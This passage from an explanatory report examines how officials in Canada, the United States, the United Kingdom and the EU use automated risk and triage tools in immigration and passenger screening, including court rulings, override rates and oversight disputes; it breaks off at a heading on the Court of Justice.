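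Officials do not always describe the visitor visa model consistently. In 2026 the minister's press secretary said that AI plays no role in decisions on applications, according to Global News' *Immigration lawyers say automation is partly driving a massive Federal Court backlog*. But IRCC's table lists the model under "automated decision making", and its 2023 reply to Parliament classified it as AI.

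### Why the judges look past the tool

A refused applicant can ask the Federal Court to review the decision. The judge considers whether the process was fair and the decision reasonable, but does not decide the application again. Under *Vavilov*, a 2019 Supreme Court ruling, a reasonable decision must be based on coherent reasoning that fits the law and the evidence.

The government tried to get a ruling on Chinook in the case of Abigail Ocran, a 28-year-old Ghanaian who wanted to study business in Calgary. An officer in Shanghai refused her application, doubting her finances, her study plan and her intention to leave. The minister's lawyers asked the Federal Court to decide whether the official record of a case was incomplete without the deleted spreadsheets. In *Abigail Ocran et Le ministre de la Citoyenneté et de l'Immigration* (2022), the judge declined because Ocran had not raised the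 issue and the parties did not disagree about it. He upheld the officer's decision on ordinary grounds. Christian (2022), in *Canada Study Permit Litigation*, describes the case as a failed attempt to win judicial approval for Chinook.

Majid Haghshenas, an Iranian who planned to start a lift installation business, directly challenged the use of the tool, arguing that the decision on his application was based on artificial intelligence. The officer had objected that his business plan forecast a first-year profit of over C$540,000 without evidence of any clients. In the Federal Court's *Majid Haghshenas and The Minister of Citizenship and Immigration* (2023), Justice Henry Brown accepted that artificial intelligence had assembled some of the input, which IRCC denies, but found that an officer had made the decision. He therefore considered the use of software irrelevant, and wrote that to hold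 otherwise "would elevate process over substance".

A refusal stands if the officer's reasons fit the evidence, regardless of which program displayed the file, and a judge can set it aside if they do not, without examining the program. Two further rules help the government. Courts presume that an officer considered all the evidence unless the applicant shows otherwise, and they require only a low level of procedural fairness for visas because foreigners have no unqualified right to enter Canada.

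This approach does not always favour the government. *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* (Karas and Asadi, 2026) describes *Safarian* (2023), in which the judge set aside a study permit refusal because its reasons were illogical. The wording was largely standard and appeared to come from Chinook, but he did not object to standard wording as such. In *Khosravi* (2023), he warned that a refusal may be unreasonable if a tool shows the officer only part of the application. In *Raja* (2023), by contrast, the applicant lost because he had no evidence that Chinook had caused the officer to miss anything.

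In *Mehrara* (2024), the court came closest to ruling on the deletion of Chinook material. Justice Battista set aside the refusals because the officer had not dealt with detailed evidence about the applicant's study plan. He did not need the Chinook material to reach that result, but he cautioned that systematically deleting it might not be best practice, especially where risk indicators were present.

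Karas and Asadi's survey, published in July 2026, discusses no later ruling on Chinook. Green & Spiegel's *4 Real Cases Where One Mistake Ruined A Canada Visa Application* describes temporary visa cases from 2026 that were decided on familiar questions. In *Vasilev*, for example, IRCC accused a Russian couple of submitting a fraudulent bank statement, and its warning letter did not tell them what the actual concern was.

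### What applicants' lawyers answer

Lawyers object that the court asks for evidence that IRCC has deleted. The Logic's *NDP calls for independent ombudsperson at IRCC* reports their complaint that applicants cannot use the missing working notes to challenge a refusal. An applicant who suspects that a risk indicator influenced the officer may be unable to prove it, and a judge will then probably treat the suspicion as speculation. This seems to me the strongest argument against the court's approach, and IRCC could largely answer it by keeping the spreadsheets.

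Good reasons can also hide a tool's influence, because the same evidence often supports more than one reasonable decision. In Ocran's case, the judge accepted that her history arguably led logically to a business course, but said that his own view of the evidence was not the question. If an on-screen warning moves an officer from one defensible decision to another, the written reasons may still be sound, and a judge who reads one file at a time will not see that the warning mattered.

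The sorting is even harder to challenge. Yameena Ansari, another lawyer quoted by Jagannathan, says that applicants have no formal way to contest how the model classified them, and that the records they can obtain contain no simple indication of whether the model played a part. *Fair process* (2025), a thesis on IRCC's systems, responds to Justice Brown's remark about process and substance by arguing that a fair process matters in itself and requires transparency, accountability and clear rules set in advance.

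Court review is also slow, and more people now seek it. The Federal Court received about 6,400 immigration cases in 2020 and over 28,000 in 2025, according to Global News. Some lawyers partly blame automation and stock refusal wording, while the department points to record numbers of decisions and limited places for immigrants. The totals don't show which explanation is right, since more refusals would produce more cases even if the quality of decisions had not changed. Andrew Koltun, a lawyer in Ontario, won a review for an Afghan refugee because an officer had not looked at all the evidence. The department then refused the application again, copying its earlier reasons and repeating the mistake. More than a year and a half later, the court had not scheduled a new hearing.

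## The United States' risk assessment for immigration detention

United States Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), an agency of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), arrests people it wants to deport and decides whether to detain them while their cases continue. In January 2013 it finished the nationwide introduction of the Risk Classification Assessment (RCA), a tool to help officers make that decision. In 2017 ICE changed the RCA so that it could still recommend detaining a person but could no longer recommend releasing one. Canada's visa software has the opposite limit, since it can approve an applicant's eligibility but cannot refuse anyone.

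### Scores for danger and flight

The law requires Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) to detain some people, including those with certain criminal convictions and those in expedited removal, a fast procedure in which an officer can order deportation without a hearing before a judge. In other cases ICE can detain the person, release them on bond, which is a deposit of at least $1,500, or release them without bond. ICE developed the Risk Classification Assessment (RCA) after a 2009 review of immigration detention, and its supporters hoped it would limit detention to people who might abscond or harm others.

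*Manipulating Risk* (Evans and Koulish, 2020) describes how the scoring worked. Evans and Koulish asked DHS for the rules in 2014. DHS first said it had no such records, and released over 1,700 pages only after they sued. It also gave them summary results for 1.4 million assessments and detailed results for 2,500.

An officer began by asking about illness, pregnancy, dependants and other reasons detention might be especially harmful. The tool then checked whether detention was mandatory and calculated two scores. The danger score was based mostly on the person's criminal record. Under the original rules, an arrest for drunk driving added seven points even without a conviction. Up to four points counted as low risk, five to 11 as medium and 12 or more as high.

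The flight score came mostly from the interview, and ties to the United States lowered it. A person who lived with close relatives (−1), had been at the same address for six months (−1) and had a child who was an American citizen (−2) would score −4, a medium risk. If they also had a lawyer (−1), they would score −5, a low risk. For someone with a clean record, that point changed the tool's output from "supervisor to determine" to release.

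The table gives the output for each pair of ratings. It covers only people who had no special vulnerability, no earlier deportation order and no charge that made detention mandatory.

| Danger | Flight risk | 2012–2013 | 2014 | From February 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Release | Release | Release |
| Low | Medium | Supervisor decides | Release | Supervisor decides |
| Low | High | Detain, bond possible | Supervisor decides | Supervisor decides |
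| Medium | Low | Supervisor decides | Supervisor decides | Supervisor decides |
| Medium | Medium | Supervisor decides | Supervisor decides | Detain, no bond |
| Medium | High | Detain, bond possible | Detain, bond possible | Detain, no bond |
| High | Low | Detain, bond possible | Detain, bond possible | Detain, no bond |
| High | Medium or high | Detain, bond possible | Detain, no bond | Detain, no bond |

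The officer could agree or disagree with the tool's recommendation, and a supervisor then made the final decision. The supervisor's screen showed the person's age, citizenship and two risk levels, the tool's recommendation, and an alert if the person had a criminal record. Supervisors could open the factors behind the risk levels but did not have to. Some facts that might favour release, such as having arrived as a child or lived in the country lawfully for years, did not count towards the scores. A supervisor had to write a reason for overriding the tool, but not for agreeing with it or for deciding a case it had left to them.

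### The direction of the overrides

The DHS Office of Inspector General (OIG), the department's internal watchdog, examined the tool's first 17 months. Its 2015 report, *U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement's Alternatives to Detention (Revised)*, gives the results of 228,095 decisions.

| The tool's output | Cases | Detained without bond | Offered bond | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detain, no bond | 119,674 | 117,291 | 226 | 2,157 |
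| Detain, bond possible | 64,892 | 42,957 | 17,933 | 4,002 |
| Release | 1,558 | 252 | 267 | 1,039 |
| Supervisor decides | 41,971 | 17,573 | 12,010 | 12,388 |

Officials overrode the tool 49,861 times. The OIG reported this as 21.9% of decisions, counting cases in which the tool made no recommendation. Excluding those cases, the override rate was 27%. In 43,476 of the overrides (87%), officials chose a stricter outcome than the tool had recommended, and in the other 6,385 they chose a milder one. They accepted 98% of its recommendations to detain without bond, but refused bond to two thirds of the people for whom it had recommended bond.

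Officials departed from the software's recommendation in more than a quarter of cases, but these overrides gave little protection to people it had wrongly recommended for detention. Of the 184,566 people it recommended for detention, with or without bond, officials released about 3% outright. A high override rate therefore does not show that human review protects people from wrongful detention, because that protection depends on overrides towards release.

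Some of the stricter decisions corrected the tool's mistakes. Evans and Koulish found that expedited removal was the largest single cause of overrides in early 2013, because the tool was recommending bond for people whom the law required ICE to detain. The second largest cause was drunk driving. In roughly 30% of cases with such a charge or conviction, supervisors refused the bond that the tool recommended. Some field offices detained all these people automatically, while others set a standard bond of $25,000. ICE had told its staff that the RCA did not replace local bond policy, so where ICE arrested someone could still matter more than their score.

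Local officers may have known better than the tool which drivers were dangerous. ICE could not check this because it did not track how often people the tool recommended for release later absconded. Evans and Koulish asked for the evidence behind the risk factors and their weights but received none.

When the tool made no recommendation, supervisors released 30% of people and offered bond to another 29%, which is some evidence that they were not set on detention. Many of these people had middling scores, so they are not comparable with the people for whom the tool recommended detention. But the figures suggest that supervisors were more willing to release someone when they did not have to contradict the software in writing.

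### Changing the tool to agree with its users

ICE responded to the overrides by changing the tool. In August 2013 it made detention automatic in expedited removal cases and let field offices skip the usual approval steps. In January 2014 it changed the scoring so that possession of most drugs counted as a moderate offence instead of a low one, and people needed fewer points to reach a medium or high danger rating. ICE told field offices that the new scores would fit both its priorities and the decisions officers were already making, and that supervisors would need to override the tool less often.

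For example, two recent traffic offences could give someone four danger points, which counted as a low risk in 2013 but a medium risk in 2014. If the person's flight risk was low, the tool recommended release in 2013, and a supervisor who wanted to detain them had to explain why. In 2014, the tool left the decision to the supervisor, who could detain the same person without overriding a recommendation.

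Other changes favored release. ICE gave more weight to family and a settled home, and the tool began to recommend release for people with a low danger score and a medium flight score. Overrides fell to 7.6% of decisions between January and August 2014. Some of this fall presumably came from correcting the error over expedited removal, but ICE did not say how much.

ICE cited the lower rate to the OIG as a sign of progress. It said that the recommendations now matched its enforcement priorities more closely, and that some overrides were desirable because supervisors needed discretion. It also rejected the OIG's suggestion that it compare its decisions with the later rulings of immigration judges, since it had not designed the RCA to predict them. The OIG replied that ICE was measuring whether the tool's recommendations matched decisions officers would have made anyway. This criticism is serious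 because if an agency adjusts a tool until its recommendations match officers' decisions, the match is no longer evidence that either is right. *The Human Factor* (Koulish 2019) also concluded from 1.4 million detention cases that officers' preferences explained changes to the tool.

In February 2015 ICE rewrote the scoring again to fit the Obama administration's new deportation priorities. Anyone who had entered without permission after 1 January 2014 received 14 points for flight risk, and nine were enough for a high rating. Ties to the United States could remove at most six points, so none of these people could get a low rating. A history of absconding no longer counted. The tool also stopped recommending bond for anyone. However, ICE stopped adding danger points for most traffic offences.

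Evans and Koulish object that being a priority for deportation does not make someone a flight risk, and point to research showing that most newly arrived asylum seekers attend their hearings. ICE had said from the start that it developed the tool to support its enforcement priorities. An agency is entitled to have such priorities, but the "flight risk" label was misleading, because a supervisor who saw a "high" rating had to open the details to learn that it reflected little more than the person's date of arrival.

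### The end of the release recommendation

On 5 June 2017, ICE removed release from the tool's possible recommendations. DHS said in a statement quoted by Defense One (2018) that the change was made "to better align" ICE's processes with President Trump's executive order on border security and immigration enforcement. DHS did not claim in the statement that the release recommendations had been inaccurate.

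Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, compared decisions made just before and just after the change, because the people ICE arrested were unlikely to have changed overnight. After the change, the tool could recommend detention or refer the case to a supervisor. It recommended detention in more than nine out of ten cases and made referrals two thirds less often than before. Hausman found that the share of people released, with or without bond, fell from around 10% to around 5%, which would mean about 500 more people in detention for every 10,000 assessed.

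Officers overrode the tool only slightly more often after it began recommending detention for almost everyone. If they had been judging each case independently of the tool, the increase should have been much larger. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who chose release. Before the change, officials had rejected well over half of the tool's release recommendations and almost none of its detention recommendations. By contrast, in one study that Hausman cites, judges using similar tools to set bail in criminal cases rejected 12% of release recommendations and over half of detention recommendations. He suggests that ICE officers may follow advice to detain because, unlike judges, they answer to superiors.

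The rules on written reasons probably explain why removing advice that officials usually rejected had such a large effect. Before June 2017, an officer who wanted to release a low-risk person could often agree with the tool. Afterwards, the officer usually had to contradict it, explain why and persuade a supervisor. ICE also changed the flight scores at the same time, and Hausman could not separate the effect of those changes from that of the missing recommendation, so either effect may have been larger.

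*Punishing with Impunity* (Koulish and Evans, 2021) reports that by 2019 ICE was detaining nearly everyone without bond, whatever their risk level. Almost 55% of the people in the data were in expedited processes with no hearing scheduled before an immigration judge. The law left ICE little choice but to detain many of them, so the tool was not the cause in every case. Almost 20% were detained although they were eligible for bond, and a different recommendation from the tool could have mattered most for them.

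Detainees could ask an immigration judge to review their detention, but this often took weeks. The judge, the detainee and the detainee's lawyer did not see the RCA result, so an error in the score could affect ICE's decision without anyone outside the agency being able to point it out.

### Velesaca v. Decker

The decline was much steeper in New York. Midpage's *Velesaca v. Wolf* (2020), a summary of the court case that followed, cites an analysis of ICE data by Hausman, which found that ICE's New York office granted release or bond in about 30–40% of cases in 2013 and 2014 but only 1–2% in 2018 and 2019. The periods differ from those in his national study, but a software change that halved releases nationwide is unlikely to explain the New York decline by itself.

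In February 2020, the New York Civil Liberties Union and The Bronx Defenders, a legal aid organisation, sued on behalf of people arrested by ICE's New York office. They argued that the office had adopted a secret policy of releasing almost nobody, and that the law required ICE to decide each case individually. According to the complaint (NYCLU, 2020), the altered tool could only recommend detention or refer the case to a supervisor, who in New York would "almost inevitably" order detention. ICE disputed the allegations.

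Judge Alvin Hellerstein granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order made before a full trial, on 31 March 2020. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Velesaca v. Decker* reports that he ordered the New York office to stop following the no-release policy and return to its pre-June 2017 practice of assessing whether each person's flight risk or danger justified detention. The plaintiffs' lawyers soon returned to court. In ACLU's *ICE Defied Court Orders, Maintained Secret No-Release Policy*, they accused ICE of continuing to use the altered tool and said that an ICE official had revealed this.

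The parties eventually settled. According to The Bronx Defenders' *Settlement Secures Right to Consideration of Release for People Arrested by ICE*, officers must document their assessment of every person, take training and consider what the person can afford when setting a bond. ICE must also report regularly to the plaintiffs' lawyers. The documentation requirement corrects a weakness of the RCA, under which only supervisors who disagreed with its recommendation had to give reasons.

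It seems to have changed outcomes only briefly, if at all. In March 2025 the lawyers told the court that the New York office had released one person and offered bond to no one between January 2024 and February 2025, according to Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE's 'No Release Policy' Is Back In Effect in New York* (2025). They put the detention rate at 99.8%, which implies a total of about 500 people. If the lawyers are right, the practice was not confined to one administration, since President Biden was in office for most of that period.

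### The tool since 2022

The OIG examined the RCA again in an audit published in June 2024. HSToday's *ICE Risk Assessment Process Not Consistent Says OIG* reports that ICE had not carried out the assessment for 33% of the people it detained. Nine of its 25 field offices completed less than three quarters of their required assessments.

This time the auditors were worried about releases. HSToday reports that in fiscal years 2022 and 2023, the tool recommended detention for 339,478 people and ICE released 11,754 of them, about 3%. The tool had rated 328 of those released as a high risk to public safety and 11,608 as a high flight risk. The auditors sampled 266 of the releases and found that officials had not sufficiently justified 190 of them. Without an explanation, a manager cannot check the decision to release someone, although that decision may have been right.

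The auditors drew this sample only from people released against the tool's advice, so it could not show whether other people were detained unnecessarily. The OIG recommended that ICE adopt a formal policy on how officers should use the RCA and justify their decisions, and make one office responsible for overseeing it.

ICE was still giving detainees risk classifications in August 2025. That month, it moved a man from a federal jail in Brooklyn to a county jail because an assault charge had put him in a higher-risk group. ICE used that classification to decide where to hold him, which doesn't show whether the RCA can recommend release again.

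## The Home Office's automated recommendations for immigration enforcement

British immigration officials, like those at ICE, use software that requires them to give a reason for rejecting a recommendation but not for accepting one. Since about 2020, the Home Office has used Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), which searches records of people who may be liable to removal from the country and recommends what staff should consider next. A second program, the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool (EMRT), has recommended whether people facing deportation should stay on a GPS tag. The Home Office has released manuals and policy documents with many passages blacked out. It does not appear to have published figures on how often officials accept the recommendations or how often the recommendations are wrong.

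### How IPIC selects a case

IPIC runs on fixed rules written by the Home Office. In a dispute over what it had to disclose, the department explained these rules to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection and freedom of information law. According to the ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), each rule includes or excludes records that meet certain conditions and produces a recommendation for the next immigration action to consider. The results appear in order of priority. The Home Office said the tool "is not trained", so it does not learn from past cases. Press reports still often call it AI, as Eastern Eye's *AI tool used by Home Office for immigration decisions raises concerns* (2024) does.

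The conditions in the rules are secret, but a hypothetical rule could select people who have lost their last appeal, hold a valid passport and have no application outstanding, and recommend that a caseworker start preparing their return. If a clerk had filed such a person's new asylum claim under someone else's name, the rule would still select the claimant, even though it was working as written. Such errors are a realistic worry. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment*, an article by a campaign group that spent a year requesting documents about IPIC, refers to thousands of cases in which people were listed with the wrong name, photograph or immigration status.

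The same article reports that IPIC processes data on detention, health, vulnerabilities and GPS tags. This data could help or harm the person concerned. A rule might keep a sick person off a removal list because of their medical record, or it might miss the illness because the record was out of date. Outsiders cannot tell how the program uses any particular item unless they can see the rules.

The Home Office's *IPIC Reference Manual* (2023) describes how managers then create work groups, filter the recommendations by action and case type, and allocate them to the groups. The Home Office says managers do this according to operational demands or priorities. Managers therefore influence which cases are selected before any caseworker opens a file, but they do not examine individual circumstances when filtering thousands of records.

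The caseworker can accept or reject the recommendation. Accepting it means that the caseworker considers the action appropriate, but staff must still enter the action in the main casework system before it can start. This extra step gives them another chance to notice a mistake, though someone who has just accepted a recommendation has little reason to reconsider it.

*Home Office signs £8.5m deal to expand use of immigration casework prioritisation* (PublicTechnology, April 2023) reported a contract to extend the IPIC tool and plans to prioritise work in other parts of the department by similar means. Eastern Eye reported that about 41,000 people were facing removal action in late 2024, that officials were using IPIC on this group, and that its recommendations covered children as well as adults.

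### An explanation for "no" but not for "yes"

According to Privacy International, the released documents show that caseworkers must give an explanation when they reject a recommendation but not when they accept one. The documents also show that caseworkers have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. The Home Office has not disputed this account of the software's design in its published replies to the ICO.

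Privacy International infers that the design pushes officials towards accepting recommendations, because rejecting one takes more work and officials face heavy targets and backlogs. This is plausible, but the group has not published any observations of caseworkers using IPIC, and the manuals cannot show how caseworkers use it in practice. The Home Office replies that it encourages staff to reject unsuitable recommendations and sets no targets for acceptances or rejections. A target for the total number of cases handled could still push officials towards accepting, since that would be the quickest way to meet it.

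There is also an innocent reason to require explanations only for rejections. If 50 caseworkers reject the same kind of recommendation because the person has a pending appeal, the people who maintain the rules can correct the faulty rule. Explanations of every acceptance would mostly be stock phrases. But when a caseworker wrongly accepts a recommendation, no explanation is recorded, so the Home Office will learn only about the mistakes its staff catch. It could reduce this problem by requiring a short reason for a random sample of acceptances, or by having a second official decide some of the same cases without seeing the recommendation.

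ICE supervisors also had to justify overrides in writing, yet they often overrode the tool, usually to detain someone. This suggests that the requirement may not deter overrides very strongly. Officials who feel strongly about a case will write the explanation, so the requirement probably matters more to a caseworker who has a vague doubt about one file and 30 others waiting.

### Does IPIC only set the order of work?

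The Home Office maintains that IPIC is not an automated decision-making tool. It told the ICO that IPIC only recommends which case a caseworker should take up next, and that a person reviews every recommendation where a decision would affect a migrant. It also said that staff do not use the rules to decide visa or residence applications, set removal directions, grant bail or choose bail conditions.

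Privacy International replies that the department's own training materials mention recommendations about EU Settlement Scheme cases, bail conditions and returns. Both accounts could be true, because IPIC might flag a person's bail conditions as due for review without recommending what they should be. The Home Office told the ICO that the list of decisions in the information request did not cover the full range of immigration casework, and that it was entitled to answer only the question asked. That is a defensible reading of freedom of information law, but it means the Home Office has denied some uses of IPIC without giving the public a full list of its uses.

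The department's two descriptions of the tool are also hard to reconcile. If IPIC only put cases in order, a caseworker could accept or reject only that order. Yet the Home Office defines acceptance as a judgement that "the immigration action is appropriate", so the recommendation must contain a proposed action. An official who opens a file marked for a particular action may look for a reason not to proceed, whereas one who opens it with no suggestion has to find a reason to proceed.

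The ICO sided with the Home Office in November 2024. Its view deserves some weight because it read the withheld passages, which the campaigners have not seen. But it decided only whether publication would be likely to harm immigration control, and it accepted the department's account of IPIC, repeating it almost word for word. It did not test how carefully caseworkers review recommendations, and it set aside most of the requester's data protection arguments as irrelevant to the exemption.

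The dispute left unresolved whether IPIC used profiling. The requester had asked why the Home Office considered the tool to be profiling with a significant effect on people, which suggests that an earlier document had described it that way. However, the department told the ICO that the tool used no profiling.

Secrecy was the main practical issue in the case. The Home Office argued that people who knew how it prioritised cases could take steps to make their own cases a very low priority. This is a good reason to withhold the exact conditions in a rule. It is a weaker reason to withhold the kinds of action that IPIC can recommend, as the requester pointed out, because knowing what a program produces does not tell people how to influence it. It is no reason to withhold the share of recommendations that officials accept.

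### The harm score and the GPS tag reviews

Since August 2021, the Home Office has been legally required to electronically monitor people on immigration bail whom it could detain because they face deportation. The chief inspector's *An inspection of the global positioning system GPS electronic monitoring* (2022) gives two exceptions, for cases where tagging would be impractical or would breach the person's human rights. *‘Constantly on edge’* (Hynes and Leslie, 2023), written for the legal charity Public Law Project and two other organisations, reports that 4,136 people were tagged under immigration bail at the end of September 2023, 56% more than a year earlier. Most wore an ankle tag, while others carried a "non-fitted device", a handheld scanner that also records their location and sounds at random several times a day until they scan a fingerprint.

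Home Office guidance requires officials to review each person's monitoring every three months. They can end it, continue it or move the person from an ankle tag to a handheld device. From November 2022, the EMRT supplied a recommendation for every review. It used the person's age, time spent on monitoring, compliance with bail and risk of harm to the public, as well as whether officials had identified them as a mentally disordered offender.

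To assess harm, the tool sorted a person's offence into one of four categories, from low to very high. The guidance does not explain exactly how the category was converted into a "harm score". Officials combined the score with the length of the person's sentence to place them in one of five tiers, which indicate how long the person should spend on each device.

| | Ankle tag | Handheld device afterwards |
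|---|---|---|
| Tier one (most serious) | 24 months | Indefinitely |
| Tier five (least serious, including people without convictions) | 3 months | 18 months |

The categories are crude. Hynes and Leslie note that the highest one ranges from possessing an offensive weapon to genocide. Sentence length should separate such cases, and officials can depart from the tiers, which the guidance calls "purely indicative". But even the least serious tier implies 21 months of monitoring, including for someone who has never been convicted of a crime. An official who follows the tiers therefore assumes from the start that a person will stay on a device through several reviews.

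Between 22 May and 14 August 2023, officials completed 1,768 reviews. They continued the monitoring unchanged in about 1,540 of them (87%) and ended it or changed the device in the other 230 or so. The 87% describes only the results of the reviews, not how often officials agreed with the EMRT's recommendations. The table shows three hypothetical ways officials could have reached the same result.

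| The tool recommended no change for | What officials did | Agreement with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| 1,538 people | Followed every recommendation | 100% |
| All 1,768 people | Overrode it for 230, always in the person's favour | 87% |
| 1,238 people | Overrode it for 300, always to keep the existing tag | 83% |

Officials are protecting people from the software in the second case, while in the third the software recommends more lenient action than officials take. The Home Office could settle the matter by publishing recommendations alongside outcomes. The same figures for IPIC, broken down by type of action and work group, would show whether some teams accept every recommendation. The manual for managers has a chapter on management information and reports, so the department can probably count acceptances already.

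Acceptance rates would show only how often officials agreed with the recommendations. To find out whether the recommendations were right, someone would have to re-examine a random sample of cases from the original documents, including cases where officials accepted the recommendation. The Home Office checks a random sample of IPIC's data and rules once a year, but it has not published the results. Errors in tagging are harder to measure, because no one can observe whether a person who stays on a tag would have complied without one. One could at least track how many people abscond after officials remove their tags.

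Reviewers seem to have had more time than visa officers. The Home Office had the equivalent of 7.57 full-time staff who did nothing but reviews, and they could call on colleagues. If they handled all 1,768 reviews alone, each completed about four per working day, which leaves nearly two hours for each review. Yet 622 quarterly reviews were overdue in July 2023. Hynes and Leslie suspect the true shortfall was much larger, because officials carried out 3,657 reviews in roughly seven months when an average of 3,547 people were tagged, and each person should have had at least two. Their estimate is rough, since people tagged for only part of the period would not all have been due two reviews. Even so, some people stayed tagged for more than three months without a review.

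The process also made it harder to remove a tag than to keep one. When the chief inspector examined the system in 2022, before the EMRT came into use, a middle-ranking manager could sign off an ordinary review, but a proposal to end tagging had to go to a more senior one. This requirement is understandable when an offender might be dangerous, but it further favours continued monitoring, whatever the software recommends.

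The Home Office has stated that it stopped using the EMRT in August 2023, but a later letter from the department appears to contradict this. In its November 2023 bail guidance, the department still told officials that they might have access to a tool that recommended whether to move people between devices, though the guidance may have been out of date. If the August date is correct, the tool was in use for about nine months, and the tagging periods it influenced could have continued long afterwards.

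### The complaint to the Information Commissioner

Privacy International complained to the ICO about both tools on 18 August 2025. Privacy International's *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government* lists the supporting material, which includes documents that other organisations obtained and evidence from lawyers whose clients the tools had affected. The 94-page submission asks for an enforcement notice to stop the Home Office processing personal data with IPIC and the EMRT, according to Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement*.

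In *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*, Privacy International argues that migrants receive no coherent information about the tools, that the Home Office collects more data than it needs, and that no clear law authorises the processing. Its claim about human review is more cautious than some of the publicity. It alleges that officials "may in certain cases" be leaving the decision to the software, which would bring those cases under the legal restrictions on solely automated decisions. To prove this, the group would need evidence of how officials handled actual cases. The Home Office holds most of that evidence, but the ICO has powers to demand it.

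Another ground may be easier to establish because it depends on whether a document exists. The law requires a written analysis of risks, called a data protection impact assessment, before high-risk processing begins, and Privacy International says the Home Office did not carry one out for the EMRT. The group had already won on a similar ground over a pilot scheme for tagging asylum seekers who arrived by small boat and other unauthorised routes. Computer Weekly reports that the ICO issued a formal warning in that case after finding that the Home Office had failed to assess how intrusive constant tracking would be.

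Computer Weekly reported that the ICO was investigating the new complaint, but no outcome appears to be public as of early December 2026. The ICO first raised the tagging pilot with the Home Office in August 2022 (ICO, 2024) and issued its warning in February 2024, about eighteen months later. At the same pace, a decision on IPIC and the EMRT would come in early 2027.

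## European Union screening of air passengers and visa-free travellers

Unlike the Home Office, the European Union has published figures on how often officials reject what their software flags. The figures cover air passengers, whom every EU country except Denmark must screen under the Passenger Name Record (PNR) Directive, a 2016 law against terrorism and serious crime. A PNR is the file an airline keeps on a booking. A second system, the European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS), will screen visitors who do not need a visa, but it has not started yet.

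### From a booking to a police check

A passenger name record contains whatever the passenger told the airline or travel agent, such as the route, contact and payment details, seat and baggage. Nobody verifies this information, and some records contain little more than a name and a flight. Airlines send the records to a Passenger Information Unit in each country 24 to 48 hours before departure.

The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2020), published with its first review of the directive, explains that the units' software compares the records with databases of wanted people and objects. These include the Schengen Information System (SIS), in which European police forces share alerts, and Interpol's list of stolen and lost travel documents. The software also checks the records against "pre-determined criteria", which officials write from past investigations. For example,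 a rule might pick out passengers who paid cash for last-minute tickets on a route popular with drug traffickers. In one case, a passenger unknown to the police matched criteria that a unit had created after arresting other smugglers, and officers found four kilograms of heroin.

A match of either kind is called a hit. A member of the unit's staff must review each hit individually, by "non-automated means", before the unit passes it to the police, customs or another authority. That authority then decides whether to question, search, arrest or secretly observe the passenger. It may not base a decision that seriously affects someone on the automated result alone.

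Review is probably more reliable for database hits than for criteria hits. To check a database hit, the reviewer has to find out whether the passenger is the person on the list, and a date of birth often settles the matter. With a criteria hit, the passenger did pay in cash and book late, and the reviewer has to judge whether this makes involvement in a serious crime likely. The file may contain nothing that settles that question.

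### What the hit rates show

According to the Commission, automated processing in 2019 flagged 0.59% of the passengers whose data the units had collected. After review, the units passed on 0.11% of those passengers, so review removed 81% of the hits. The Commission's 2018 figures imply that review removed 84%.

German figures vary much more. *Passenger data at German police* (2021), a blog report on an interior ministry answer to parliament, gives the figures for 2019 and 2020. Germany's federal government (the Bundesregierung) gives later figures in two answers to members of parliament, *Sachstand und Gesetzgebungsvorhaben zur Fluggastdatenspeicherung in Deutschland* (2025) and *Verarbeitung von Fluggastdaten in Deutschland im Jahr 2025* (2026).

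| | Flagged by software | Passed on after review | Removed by review |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, 2018 | 0.25% of passengers | 0.04% of passengers | 84% |
| EU, 2019 | 0.59% of passengers | 0.11% of passengers | 81% |
| Germany, 2019 | 111,588 hits | 1,960 | 98% |
| Germany, 2020 | 78,179 hits | 5,347 | 93% |
| Germany, 2024 | 214,240 cases | 89,982 | 58% |
| Germany, 2025 | 247,042 cases | 100,406 | 59% |

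The later German counts combine several hits on the same passenger and flight into one case, and they include many alerts about objects. The software or the data may also have improved. The fall in the removal rate therefore does not show that reviewers became less strict.

Europe's passenger units discarded about four in five of the software's hits, so their reviewers are not simply confirming what it produces. By contrast, ICE officials accepted 98% of their tool's recommendations to detain people without bond. Many of the mistakes in the European hits are probably easy to spot. The German system often confuses people with similar names, and booking data often lacks a date of birth. German reviewers also seem to have a reasonable amount of time. The unit had 100 staff in June 2026, so if all of them did nothing but review, each would handle about 11 cases per working day. In practice they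 have less time, because the unit also received over 7,000 requests to search its records in 2025.

However, some discarded hits are correct. One country told the Commission that it discarded a large majority of its matches because it could not confirm the passengers' identities without more data. Some of those passengers may have been the people the police wanted. Reviewers must also discard hits on people who really are under an alert if the offence is too minor to be covered by the directive.

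The removal rate also depends on how widely a country searches. Some countries compare passengers only with certain SIS alerts, and some do not use the SIS for this at all. Others search every category of alert and leave reviewers to sort the matches, so they will tend to have a higher removal rate even if their reviewers are no more careful.

The figures also cannot show how many mistakes remain after review. Suppose that 100 of the 590 people flagged in the example above deserve a closer look. One team of reviewers passes on 95 of them and 15 of the others. Another team passes on 40 of them and 70 of the others. Both teams pass on 110 people and remove 81% of the hits, but the second misses most of the people it should find and wrongly passes on 70 others. Neither figure would include people the software failed to flag.

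Following up the hits that each team passed on would help to tell them apart, but the passenger units often cannot do this because the authorities that receive the hits give them little feedback, citing confidentiality, data protection and the length of investigations.

German police records provide a partial check. On 12,819 occasions in 2025, officers met a passenger and confirmed that this was the person named in an alert. Of these alerts, 1,556 were for arrest. Another 76,204 referrals concerned objects, and the government has no figures on their outcomes. The totals may not use the same unit. If they do, about 24,200 referrals concerned people or travel patterns, and officers found the right person in just over half of these. The rest were not necessarily mistakes, because some people do not take the flights they book.

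The Commission concluded that the systems delivered "targeted results" because the units passed on so few passengers. But a low percentage does not show whether they were the right passengers. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, objected that the Commission's few success stories had to be weighed against the mass of data that the units process. The Commission acknowledged that the national statistics were not standardised enough for "hard quantitative analysis".

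### The Court of Justice on human review

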